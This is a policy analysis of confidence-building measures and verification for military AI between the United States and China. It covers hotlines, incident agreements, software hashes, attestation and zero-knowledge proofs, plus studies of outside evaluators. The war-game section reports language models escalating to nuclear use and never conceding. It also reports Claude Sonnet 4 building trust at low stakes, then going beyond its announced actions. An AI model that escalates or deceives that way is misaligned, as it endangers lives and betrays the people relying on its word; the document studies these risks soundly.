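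Leaders also used the line for threats. Two days later Kosygin warned of possible military action if Israel did not stop its advance, and Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. During the October 1973 war, Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to complain about Israeli ceasefire breaches. His most alarming message suggested that Soviet forces might intervene alone, but it reached Washington through the Soviet ambassador rather than the hotline. The United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide in response.

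Both crises ended without a clash between the superpowers, but historians cannot know whether they would have done so without the hotline. The *Liberty* message is the best evidence that the hotline helped, because it answered a specific question the Soviet side was likely to ask.

### Did the Incidents at Sea agreement reduce encounters?

In May 1967 Soviet warships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Talks between the two navies led to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Captains had to keep clear of the other side's formations and could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at its ships. They also had to signal their intentions when manoeuvring close together. Each side had to give three to five days' notice of exercises that might endanger shipping. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers met every year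 to review them.

Serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by 1974, according to a commonly cited count. The agreement does not explain the whole decline, because relations were improving generally and the two countries signed their first major nuclear arms agreement the day after this one. But the navies kept up their annual reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when many other contacts stopped, which suggests that both found the reviews useful.

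The agreement did not stop deliberate collisions, because such agreements can restrain a reckless captain but not one who is following government policy. In February 1988, two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow rejected the American claim to a right of passage there.

Rules can still limit the violence when a clash is deliberate. In June 2020, Indian and Chinese troops fought on their disputed Himalayan border, and at least 24 soldiers died. The two sides generally avoided firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005. Horowitz and Scharre argue in their CNAS report that this probably reduced the death toll.

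### When China did not answer

The United States and China have had a maritime safety agreement since 1998 and rules for air and sea encounters since 2014, but dangerous encounters have continued. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. This is the American count, and China blames American patrols near its coast for the encounters.

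Communication between the United States and China has failed during several crises. After a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided in April 2001, the American ambassador in Beijing spent about twelve hours trying to get a Chinese official to respond. In August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon and immediately requested a call between the defence ministers, but China declined.

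China also turned down a meeting between the defence ministers in November 2024, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024). Declining a scheduled meeting is less serious than ignoring an emergency call, but in both cases China refused contact to express displeasure.

China has a reason for this beyond displeasure. If the United States can count on a call to defuse an incident, patrols near China's coast become less risky, and the United States may run more of them. Slow replies may also reflect how China makes decisions, since the officer who answers may not be allowed to speak until senior leaders have met. An AI accident would make that delay more dangerous, because other vessels with the same fault could still be at sea during a twelve-hour wait.

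The record has improved recently. The Chinese and US militaries held their fourth meeting on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers met in Shanghai later that month and reviewed how each side had applied the 2014 encounter rules. Regular meetings make officers more likely to know whom to call, but they do not show that anyone will answer in a crisis.

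### The proposed autonomous incidents agreement

Horowitz and Scharre propose examining an autonomous incidents agreement, but they stop short of recommending one. It would extend the approach of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to autonomous systems, especially at sea and in the air, and set rules for how they behave near foreign forces. It could also include advance notice of deployments in disputed areas and a way for officers to ask questions, possibly through a hotline.

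Such rules are especially useful because other states can observe compliance. B can measure on radar whether A's vessel kept 500 metres away, even though it cannot read the vessel's software. Horowitz and Scharre compare such rules with maritime prize law, the old rules on capturing ships in wartime, which governed captains whose orders took months to reach them.

Ideally, they write, a state would hurt itself by breaking the rules. For instance, a government could announce, without waiting for a treaty, that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired on first. If every navy did the same, none would gain by shooting first.

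Such rules can collapse when breaking them brings a large military advantage. In the First World War, submarines could not follow prize law without surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and states soon abandoned the rules. An autonomous vessel that had to broadcast its position would be similarly exposed in wartime. The agreement is therefore more realistic for peacetime patrols and crises than for war.

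The 1972 rules assumed that each ship had a captain. Without one, at least five things have to change:

- Signals: a captain can read flags and answer a radio call. An autonomous vessel needs a small set of machine-readable signals, such as "stop" and "keep clear", and a named person ashore who can answer questions.
- Lost contact: a vessel with no radio link cannot receive a recall order. Horowitz and Scharre warn that it could go on fighting after leaders had agreed a ceasefire. The states would have to agree on what a vessel does when it loses contact, such as stopping or leaving the area.
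- Intent: after a collision, investigators can ask a captain why the ship turned. For an autonomous vessel they need its logs, its mission limits and the name of the officer who set them.
- Correction: a navy can discipline a reckless captain, but every vessel with the same software may share the same fault. The owner should therefore suspend that version in the area until it finds the cause.
- Recovery: nobody is aboard to object if a foreign navy takes the vessel away. In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later. An agreement could set a deadline for returning such vehicles.

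States would also need to test how their systems behave together. Suppose one country's vessel turns right to avoid a collision, and another's is programmed to block any ship that turns towards it. Each works as designed, but they may close in on each other. Engineers could find such conflicts by running both sets of published rules in a simulator, without either country sharing its code.

Closing certain waters to autonomous vessels would avoid these interactions. But the waters where a collision would be most dangerous are often claimed by two states, and a government may worry that staying out would weaken its claim. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect closures to work best where both sides already accept that the area is in dispute.

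### Can other states trust a marking?

A marking could be paint, a light, a flag or a radio broadcast that shows how autonomous a vehicle is. Pilots already do something similar when they tilt a wing to show another aircraft the missiles underneath. The other pilot can see the missiles themselves, though, while nobody can learn anything about a vehicle's software from a painted stripe. A navy could put an "autonomous" mark on a remotely controlled boat so that a deliberate ramming would look like an accident.

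A mark applied in good faith can also mislead. Many vessels are remotely controlled until the link fails and then steer themselves, so a painted mark would be wrong part of the time. A broadcast signal could change with the mode, but an enemy could jam it. Horowitz and Scharre note that operators have sometimes misunderstood the automation in their own equipment. A foreign captain who trusts a mark but misunderstands it may be worse off than one who sees no mark.

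Erik Lin-Greenberg found in war games that players retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. Marking a vessel as uncrewed could therefore calm its owner if it is sunk, because the owner would know that the attacker did not intend to kill anyone. But the marking could also make sinking the vessel more tempting. The most useful marking would probably show only that nobody is aboard and how to contact the operator, since both are easier to define than a level of autonomy.

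### What the United States and China agreed in 2024 and 2026

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers the decision to launch but not the software that informs it, so a person who ordered a launch because of a false alarm from an AI warning system would still meet its terms. Nuclear powers that never intended to automate the decision give up little by making such a promise, but it does at least rule out automatic retaliation.

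The agreement of September 2026 was broader. Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, and American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. According to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), the Chinese account of the summit that followed affirmed that AI must remain under human control.

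The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. It is a good sign that both sides confirmed the channel in such similar terms, because governments often describe the same meeting differently.

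The two armed forces also made a separate commitment at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) likewise treats the memorandum and the AI channel as different projects.

Several meetings took place in November, but few details are public. A Pentagon official responsible for China policy led the American side at the Washington talks on 2 and 3 November, and a senior colonel led the Chinese side. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that they discussed further channels and faster ways to communicate. The Chinese defence ministry's account, in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), stresses avoiding miscalculation, and neither account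 mentions AI.

By mid-November, disagreements within the American administration were slowing the US-China memorandum on preventing military incidents, according to a Russian magazine's summary of South China Morning Post reporting (Церковный, 2026, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*). No signed text appears to be public.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI security risks, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a further agreement that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The report includes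 no Chinese confirmation.

Bessent also gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. A could keep that promise and still have the patrol vessel collision, because a human officer presumably sent the vessel out and a patrol is not a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

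### What the AI incident channel leaves undefined

The 1963 hotline agreement was modest, but it specified far more practical details than the United States and China have made public about theirs.

| | 1963 hotline | 2026 AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| When to use it | In an emergency, as leaders judge | "Serious" incidents, with no public definition |
| Who runs it | Each government staffs its own end | Not public |
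| How fast | Prompt delivery to the leader, no deadline for a reply | "Prompt" notices, no public procedure |
| Military systems | Any subject | Not stated |

The most serious omission is a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would justify using the channel and what each side would report. Without a threshold, an official who is unsure whether to report a problem will probably wait, especially if the report would embarrass their government. It would help to list examples, such as an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network or an autonomous vehicle that crosses a border.

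Bessent's later remarks suggest he has civilian models in mind. On 11 November he described prompt notices about serious incidents involving each country's models and exchanges on how to test models before release, but he gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

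A runaway patrol vessel could therefore be covered by neither project, because the AI channel may not cover weapons and the military memorandum may not mention software. In practice a government would probably use an existing military line, but the officer who answered might know nothing about the vessel's software and have no authority to suspend it. The simplest solution would be to add a sentence on uncrewed systems to the military memorandum and have a duty officer on each side who can reach the people who operate them.

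The governments may also disagree about how far to go. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A two-country phone line is hardly global governance, but an agreement with binding deadlines and inspections of logs might meet resistance in Washington as well as Beijing.

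### What war games show about escalation

War games provide some evidence that autonomous systems and language models can make a crisis worse. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a RAND game in which players represented countries in a future Asian crisis with many autonomous forces. The speed of those forces led to escalation the players had not intended. Because the study relied on a single game, it shows that this could happen but not how often it would happen.

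In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a language model each lead an invented country for 14 turns. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike. All five models tested, which are now long out of date, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

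Newer models have not clearly done better. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. In 86 per cent of the games, an accident somewhat like the collision escalated an action beyond what the model had chosen. But no real lives were at stake in the games, and no government is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use.

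Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The simulated teams could be more aggressive than the human ones, and changes in the scenario strongly affected their behavior. A military staff that asks a model how to respond to a collision might therefore get more aggressive advice than its own officers would give.

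None of these studies tested whether a hotline or a code of behaviour reduces escalation. An experiment could give every team the collision scenario and let a randomly chosen half use a hotline. If 40 per cent of teams retaliated without the hotline and 20 per cent with it, researchers would need about 80 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That would be a large war game, but it would cost far less than a naval exercise.

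### Could a state use the channel to deceive or stall?

A government that plans an attack can use a hotline to lie. In 1962, while offensive missiles were on their way to Cuba, Soviet officials used private contacts to assure President Kennedy that they were putting none there. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar pattern in Payne's games. It usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, which built trust, and then went further than it had announced as the conflict grew.

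A state can also blame AI software for an attack it ordered. Suppose that before A calls, B thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the collision was an accident. A would certainly say it was an accident if that were true, and there is a 90 per cent chance that A would say so even if it was deliberate. A's claim should then raise B's estimate only to about 82 per cent (0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90)).

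Actions that B can see are better evidence. Suppose A would stop all similar vessels within half an hour in 90 per cent of accidents, but in only 20 per cent of deliberate attacks, because an attacker wants to keep its forces moving. If B's radar shows that they have stopped, B's estimate of the chance that the incident was an accident should rise to about 95 per cent, whether or not A has called. The call is still useful because A can use it to tell B what to look for. An offer to pay for the damage and hand over the logs would add further evidence, though A could edit the logs first.

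Stalling is a danger if B feels obliged to wait during a call. An agreement should therefore state that a call does not suspend either side's right to defend itself, and the captain should keep judging approaching vessels by the code. B might lose some time to a false explanation, but without a channel it would have to respond to a genuine accident with no explanation.

Repeated excuses are easier to detect if the agreement requires a state to suspend faulty software. After one collision, A can plausibly blame version 4 of its navigation program. If a vessel running version 4 rams another frigate a week later, A has either broken its promise to suspend the software or ordered the attack, and B has grounds to hold A responsible in either case.

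## Can one state check what another says about its military AI?

One state can check where another's drones fly and how they behave near its border, but it has no proven way to check the software inside them. After the collision in the previous section, country B can see on radar that country A's patrol vessels have stopped, but not whether A has removed version 4 of the navigation program or only switched the vessels off for a day. Engineers have built tools that could help answer such questions, and one has worked on a large language model, but no public test appears to have used any of them on a weapon's AI.

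### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Missiles are large and slow to build. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, though covers hid the warheads' design. Adding warheads after the inspectors left would have taken time and risked discovery.

A soldier can copy a targeting program onto a memory card, hide the card during an inspection and reload the program afterwards. A software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing its exterior. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that software develops quickly, has complex supply chains and often has both civilian and military uses.

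The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the difficulty of checking depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian life. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts their comparison of missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Inspectors have to look more closely when uses are hard to distinguish, and if the technology is also highly integrated, a closer look exposes more that has nothing to do with weapons.

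Military AI does badly on both counts. The drone's vehicle classifier could also count lorries at a port, and the finance ministry may use the same language model that summarises intelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about the race to build superintelligence, concludes from this argument that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

### How an inspection can help an attacker

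An inspection thorough enough to convince a rival may also help that rival attack the state being inspected. Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is a main reason arms control is rare.

Suppose state A says that its drone never attacks vehicles it labels as civilian. State B's engineers would have to run thousands of images through the drone's classifier to learn how accurate those labels are. The results would also show which military trucks the classifier mistakes for civilian ones, and B could paint its own trucks to match.

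Ideally, inspectors would learn the answer to one question and nothing else. Nuclear scientists have come fairly close to this. From 2007, British and Norwegian researchers developed a detector that measured the radiation from a sealed container but showed inspectors only a green or red light, depending on whether it found weapons-grade plutonium. Software has no equivalent signature that distinguishes a safe targeting program from a dangerous one.

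Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, uses "filterability" for the goal of letting the inspected state confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting them to ignore what they didn't need. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks of unneeded information in six limited tasks, but notes that this work doesn't show the method would withstand a hostile state.

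Answers that look harmless individually can reveal sensitive information when combined. If A reports every software update, B learns how often A updates its drones, and a sudden burst of updates might reveal preparations for an operation. B can also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. A must therefore consider what the data might reveal in future, and better monitoring technology can make it less willing to agree.

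### Lessons from the nuclear test ban

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some sites, and they might have spied while they were there. The two sides did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

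Science could not settle the number of inspections, because physicists can calculate the odds of catching a secret test but a government has to decide which odds it can accept. Suppose, in an invented example, that instruments record 20 unexplained tremors in a year, five of which are secret tests, and that an inspection always identifies a test. Three randomly chosen inspections would have about a 60 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have about a 92 per cent chance. If there were only one secret test, the chances would fall to 15 and 35 per cent.

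Opponents of an agreement can exploit the remaining doubt. A state could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity, but how well this would hide the test depended on the rock, the construction and other signs the tester might leave. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a test ban assumed the easiest conditions for cheating, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. An opponent of an AI agreement could likewise insist that inspectors be able to find every hidden copy of a program, which no method can do.

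Daley's main argument is that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

To slow this cycle, Daley proposes that rival states' experts test monitoring methods together before their governments commit to positions. The experts would agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to try, then publish their conclusions and error margins while keeping the details confidential. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing methods that states later adopted for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades, which is far too long for AI.

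### Demonstrations and physical inspections

A demonstration can prove that a system is able to do something. If state A's vessel stops when state B's officers send the agreed signal, the vessel can obey that signal. But the officers can't tell whether software or a hidden remote operator stopped it. They could rule out a remote operator by testing the vessel where only their own radio signal can reach it.

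Demonstrations are much weaker evidence that a system *can't* do something. Suppose A says that its drone needs a human command to fire. B's officers cut the radio link and watch the drone return to base without firing. They learn how the software behaved that day, but it may have another mode that A didn't switch on.

Physical inspections can sometimes rule out a capability. A drone without a radio receiver can't receive commands in flight, and one without a weapon mount or explosives can't carry out a strike. A drone with only a very simple processor can't run a large vision model. Inspectors can check these things without seeing any code. However, the inspected state could fit a better processor after they leave, and capable chips keep getting smaller.

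Communication links are less conclusive. A steady video signal from the drone and commands going back suggest that someone is controlling it. Since the traffic is normally encrypted, B can't tell whether the operator is choosing targets or watching the software choose them. Most modern drones also have a radio link, even if they can operate without it.

### Logs of who authorised an attack

A log could record who authorised each engagement, when, against what target and with which software version. A could rewrite the log after an incident, but can make such changes detectable by using a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if the file changes. A puts the hash of each log entry into the next one and sends B the latest hash every evening. If A later changes an old entry, the log no longer matches the hashes B received.

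A would not have to hand over the whole log, either. Engineers can combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. If the log has 1,024 entries, A can show B one entry and ten hashes, and B can confirm that the entry belongs to the log without seeing the other 1,023.

This would prove that A hasn't altered an entry since it sent the hash, but not that the entry was true when A wrote it. For example, an entry could credit an officer with a decision that the software made. A could also leave out a strike. B can partly guard against omissions by asking for the entry on any strike it saw, because a missing entry would be hard to explain.

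### Checking a hash, from commitment to inspection

The same technique can show whether software has changed. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so even a tiny change is obvious. No publicly known method can recover a file from its hash or produce a second file with the same hash.

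Suppose A tells B that its 100 border drones run version 7, which can't fire without an operator's command. They could check the software in four steps:

1. In January, A joins the version 7 file *m* to a long random number *r*, calculates the hash *h* = SHA-256(*r*, *m*) and gives *h* to B. A keeps *r* and *m* secret.
2. In June, A lines up the drones and B picks 20 at random.
3. A device that both countries trust reads the software from each drone, adds *r* and calculates the hash again.
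4. The device compares the result with *h* and shows only "match" or "no match".

Without the random number, B could identify a file that was a public model or a short list of settings by hashing every likely version until one matched. The sample size determines how much B learns. If ten of the 100 drones ran different software, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 90 per cent of the time.

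The third step is the hardest. If B's inspectors copied the drone's memory, they would have the software. If the drone calculated its own hash, a program that A had altered could output the hash from January. The countries would therefore have to build the reading device together, perhaps making several so that B could choose one for the inspection and take another apart.

If all 20 match, B knows that those drones held the same file in June that A committed to in January. B still doesn't know that the file is safe or that it requires an operator's command, since A could have committed to a fully autonomous program from the start. A could also keep a second version on a server and load it within minutes of the inspectors' departure. The hash must also cover every settings file, or A could raise the permitted number of attacks from two to fifty and still pass.

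The check becomes more useful when A combines it with an observed test. If B's officers watch version 7 perform in several kinds of terrain and the device records its hash that day, a later match shows that the inspected drones carry the software B saw tested. A would have to repeat the test after each major update to keep the evidence current.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware could let B check which software A's drone has loaded, a process engineers call attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key into a protected chip. When the drone starts, the chip hashes the software as it loads. B sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. Because the number is new, A can't replay an old response. B could request this check every day instead of sending inspectors twice a year.

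A signed answer proves that a chip holding that key measured that software, but not that the chip is in the right drone. A could pass B's request to an approved drone in a hangar and relay the reply. B also has to trust the manufacturer, which is harder if the manufacturer is in A.

Attestation is also easier to defeat when the owner has physical control of the hardware. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from computers with Intel's secure hardware. An army could spend far more on extracting keys from its own drones, and no one would be watching. Attestation seems more promising for commanders who want to detect intruders in their own force's systems than for checking a government that wants to cheat.

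### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. State A could use one to prove to state B that the software it registered in January gave a certain label to a certain image, without showing B the software.

It may seem that B would have to repeat the whole calculation, but a few random checks can be enough. A neural network spends most of its effort multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose A claims that table X times table Y gives table Z. B picks a random list *v* of zeros and ones and checks whether

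X(Y*v*) = Z*v*

A wrong Z passes each check at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 independent checks is below one in a million. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion steps, while each check takes about three million. Zero-knowledge systems combine similar random checks with commitments that keep the numbers hidden.

The most relevant prototype is FlashProve, presented in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). It lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

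*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. Committing to the model took about 39 minutes, and the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words, was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs cost about 72 times as much per chip as running the model normally, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load.

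The team proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that the protocol accepts only true statements and keeps the model secret. The team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the working code match exactly. People still have to manually audit the program that produces the proofs. A fault in that program shouldn't let a false proof pass, but it could leak the secrets the proof is supposed to protect.

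FlashProve couldn't run on a small drone because it needs a data-centre chip and about 290 gigabytes of additional memory. After the drone landed, A could produce the proofs from stored images, but a proof would cover only the step from image to label. It wouldn't show that the image came from the drone's camera, that the drone acted on the label or that the label was right.

### Monitoring large computing clusters

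Governments could also monitor the data centres that train AI models. These are easier to find than software because they need thousands of advanced chips and a lot of power. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size in advance. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

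Such monitoring could show that a large training run took place, but not what the model was for. It would also miss most of the software in this field. A standard image classifier takes roughly 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations to train, while the largest language models have taken more than 10²⁵, at least a million times as many. A rule aimed at the largest models would not cover the drone's classifier. It might cover the model behind a military planning assistant, though an army could adapt an existing model with far less computing.

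The threshold would also become less useful over time, because more efficient training would let a state build a stronger model without crossing it, and reasoning models can improve by computing for longer when they answer. Daley adds that a system that discovers a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A country that expects a lasting advantage from its lead has little reason to join.

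NIPP, an American think tank, objects more broadly that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the arms-control method of counting and capping weapons doesn't fit it. This is a strong argument against a numerical limit on military AI, but a weaker one against Daley's proposal, which requires warning of large runs and leaves each side free to continue.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

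AI companies have begun to let outsiders check their claims without publishing the evidence. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, would receive access like an employee's. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, METR's staff see the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

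EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR assessors work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's own precautions, which include six levels of confidentiality and code names for unreleased models.

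The first results came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. They could still publish their main conclusions about risk, with a table showing which important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Assessors who keep secrets can evidently still disagree with their host in public, although readers have to take much of their reasoning on trust.

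The redactions probably depended on the subject. An earlier METR pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, involved almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. That pilot examined the risk of misbehaving AI agents, while the October assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which competitors would want to know. Information about a weapon's weaknesses would be even more sensitive.

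OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence because it is confidential, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot but argued that it did not provide the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

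States could borrow two features of these arrangements. One is the assessor's right to say what it was not allowed to see or publish, so readers can judge how far to trust its conclusions. The other, proposed in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is that assessors try to confirm or disprove specific claims. Engineers could investigate a claim such as "this drone can't fire without a command", but not "we use AI responsibly". They would need the complete drone, because the software around an AI model can change how the model behaves.

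Two rival states would have much more trouble finding assessors they both trust. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company can't revoke. A government could expel inspectors just as easily, and would suspect those from a rival country of spying. Daley suggests a panel that both sides have cleared or trust, which might include engineers from neutral states. But Anthropic doesn't see METR as a military threat, so its openness to METR is weak evidence of what an army would allow.

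### Do confidence-building measures need verification?

Many confidence-building measures work without verification. A hotline call or a notice of a patrol can prevent a misunderstanding between governments that want to avoid one, and states that insisted on inspections first might get neither the inspections nor the measures. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that even arms control has not always relied on legally binding agreements. States may also be unwilling to pay for thorough verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that they would probably accept less costly checks for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a low priority, though it says this might change.

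The opposite view is that a promise does little good if nobody can check it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* warns that agreements on military AI may bring limited security without credible verification. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists four conditions that help arms control succeed, one of which is the ability to confirm that others are complying, although it accepts means other than formal inspections.

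These warnings concern arms control, where a state gives up something useful and may gain by cheating. They apply less to a notice that two self-steering vessels will patrol a strait on Tuesday. If A sends three, B will see the third on radar, and A will have gained very little from the false notice. The warnings also apply less to rules about distance and signals, which B can check with its own sensors.

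They apply fully to a promise that a person will approve every strike. B can't observe whether A keeps it, and could suffer badly if it relaxed its defences and A had lied. B should welcome such a promise but plan as if A might break it. Before either side relied on a hash check for its border drones, their engineers could test one on a civilian drone with public software. One team would try to cheat while the other tried to catch it.

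## What have states agreed to, and do voluntary measures delay binding rules?

States have made several sets of voluntary commitments on military AI, but nobody checks whether they keep them, and no treaty deals specifically with the technology. Voluntary measures do not seem to be the main reason binding rules are delayed. A bigger obstacle is that any one of 128 states can block an agreement in the forum where the main negotiations take place.

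The table shows what four of the commitments ask for. An empty cell means that the text has no clear provision on that property.

| Commitment | Transparency | Explainability | Reliability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles (2019) | | | Assess and reduce risks during design and testing | Consider hacking, false data and theft by terrorists |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Open methods and data to a force's own auditors | | Test for well-defined uses throughout a system's life | Include security in the tests |
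| Seoul Blueprint for Action (2024) | Exchange good practice | Staff should be able to explain and trace outputs | Add safeguards against malfunction | Keep the technology from irresponsible users |
| General Assembly resolution 80/58 (2025) | Share views at a UN meeting | | | |

### The eleven guiding principles of 2019

The CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons by consensus in 2019. The United States, Russia, China and Israel all accepted them, but at least one of the four stayed out of or voted against every other commitment in the table. Under the principles, humanitarian law applies to these weapons and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

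Agreement was possible partly because the principles mostly restate existing law or leave the details to each state. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the SIPRI yearbook, describes how one of those details, human control, has since divided states. Most accept that the human control a weapon needs depends on the context. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argue that humanitarian law already requires such control, while the United States considers it useful guidance but not a legal requirement. A state that shares the US view can endorse the principles and still regard human control as legally optional.

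Under the principles, states that develop or buy these weapons should consider protection against hacking and false data. The expert group's later draft, from December 2025, had no provision on either. But the principles set up no reporting or reviews, so a state can ignore them without anyone noticing.

### The Political Declaration and its present standing

The United States launched its Political Declaration in February 2023 and issued a revised version with ten measures that November. Marijan counted 54 endorsers, including Japan, South Korea and most European states. China and Russia did not endorse the declaration.

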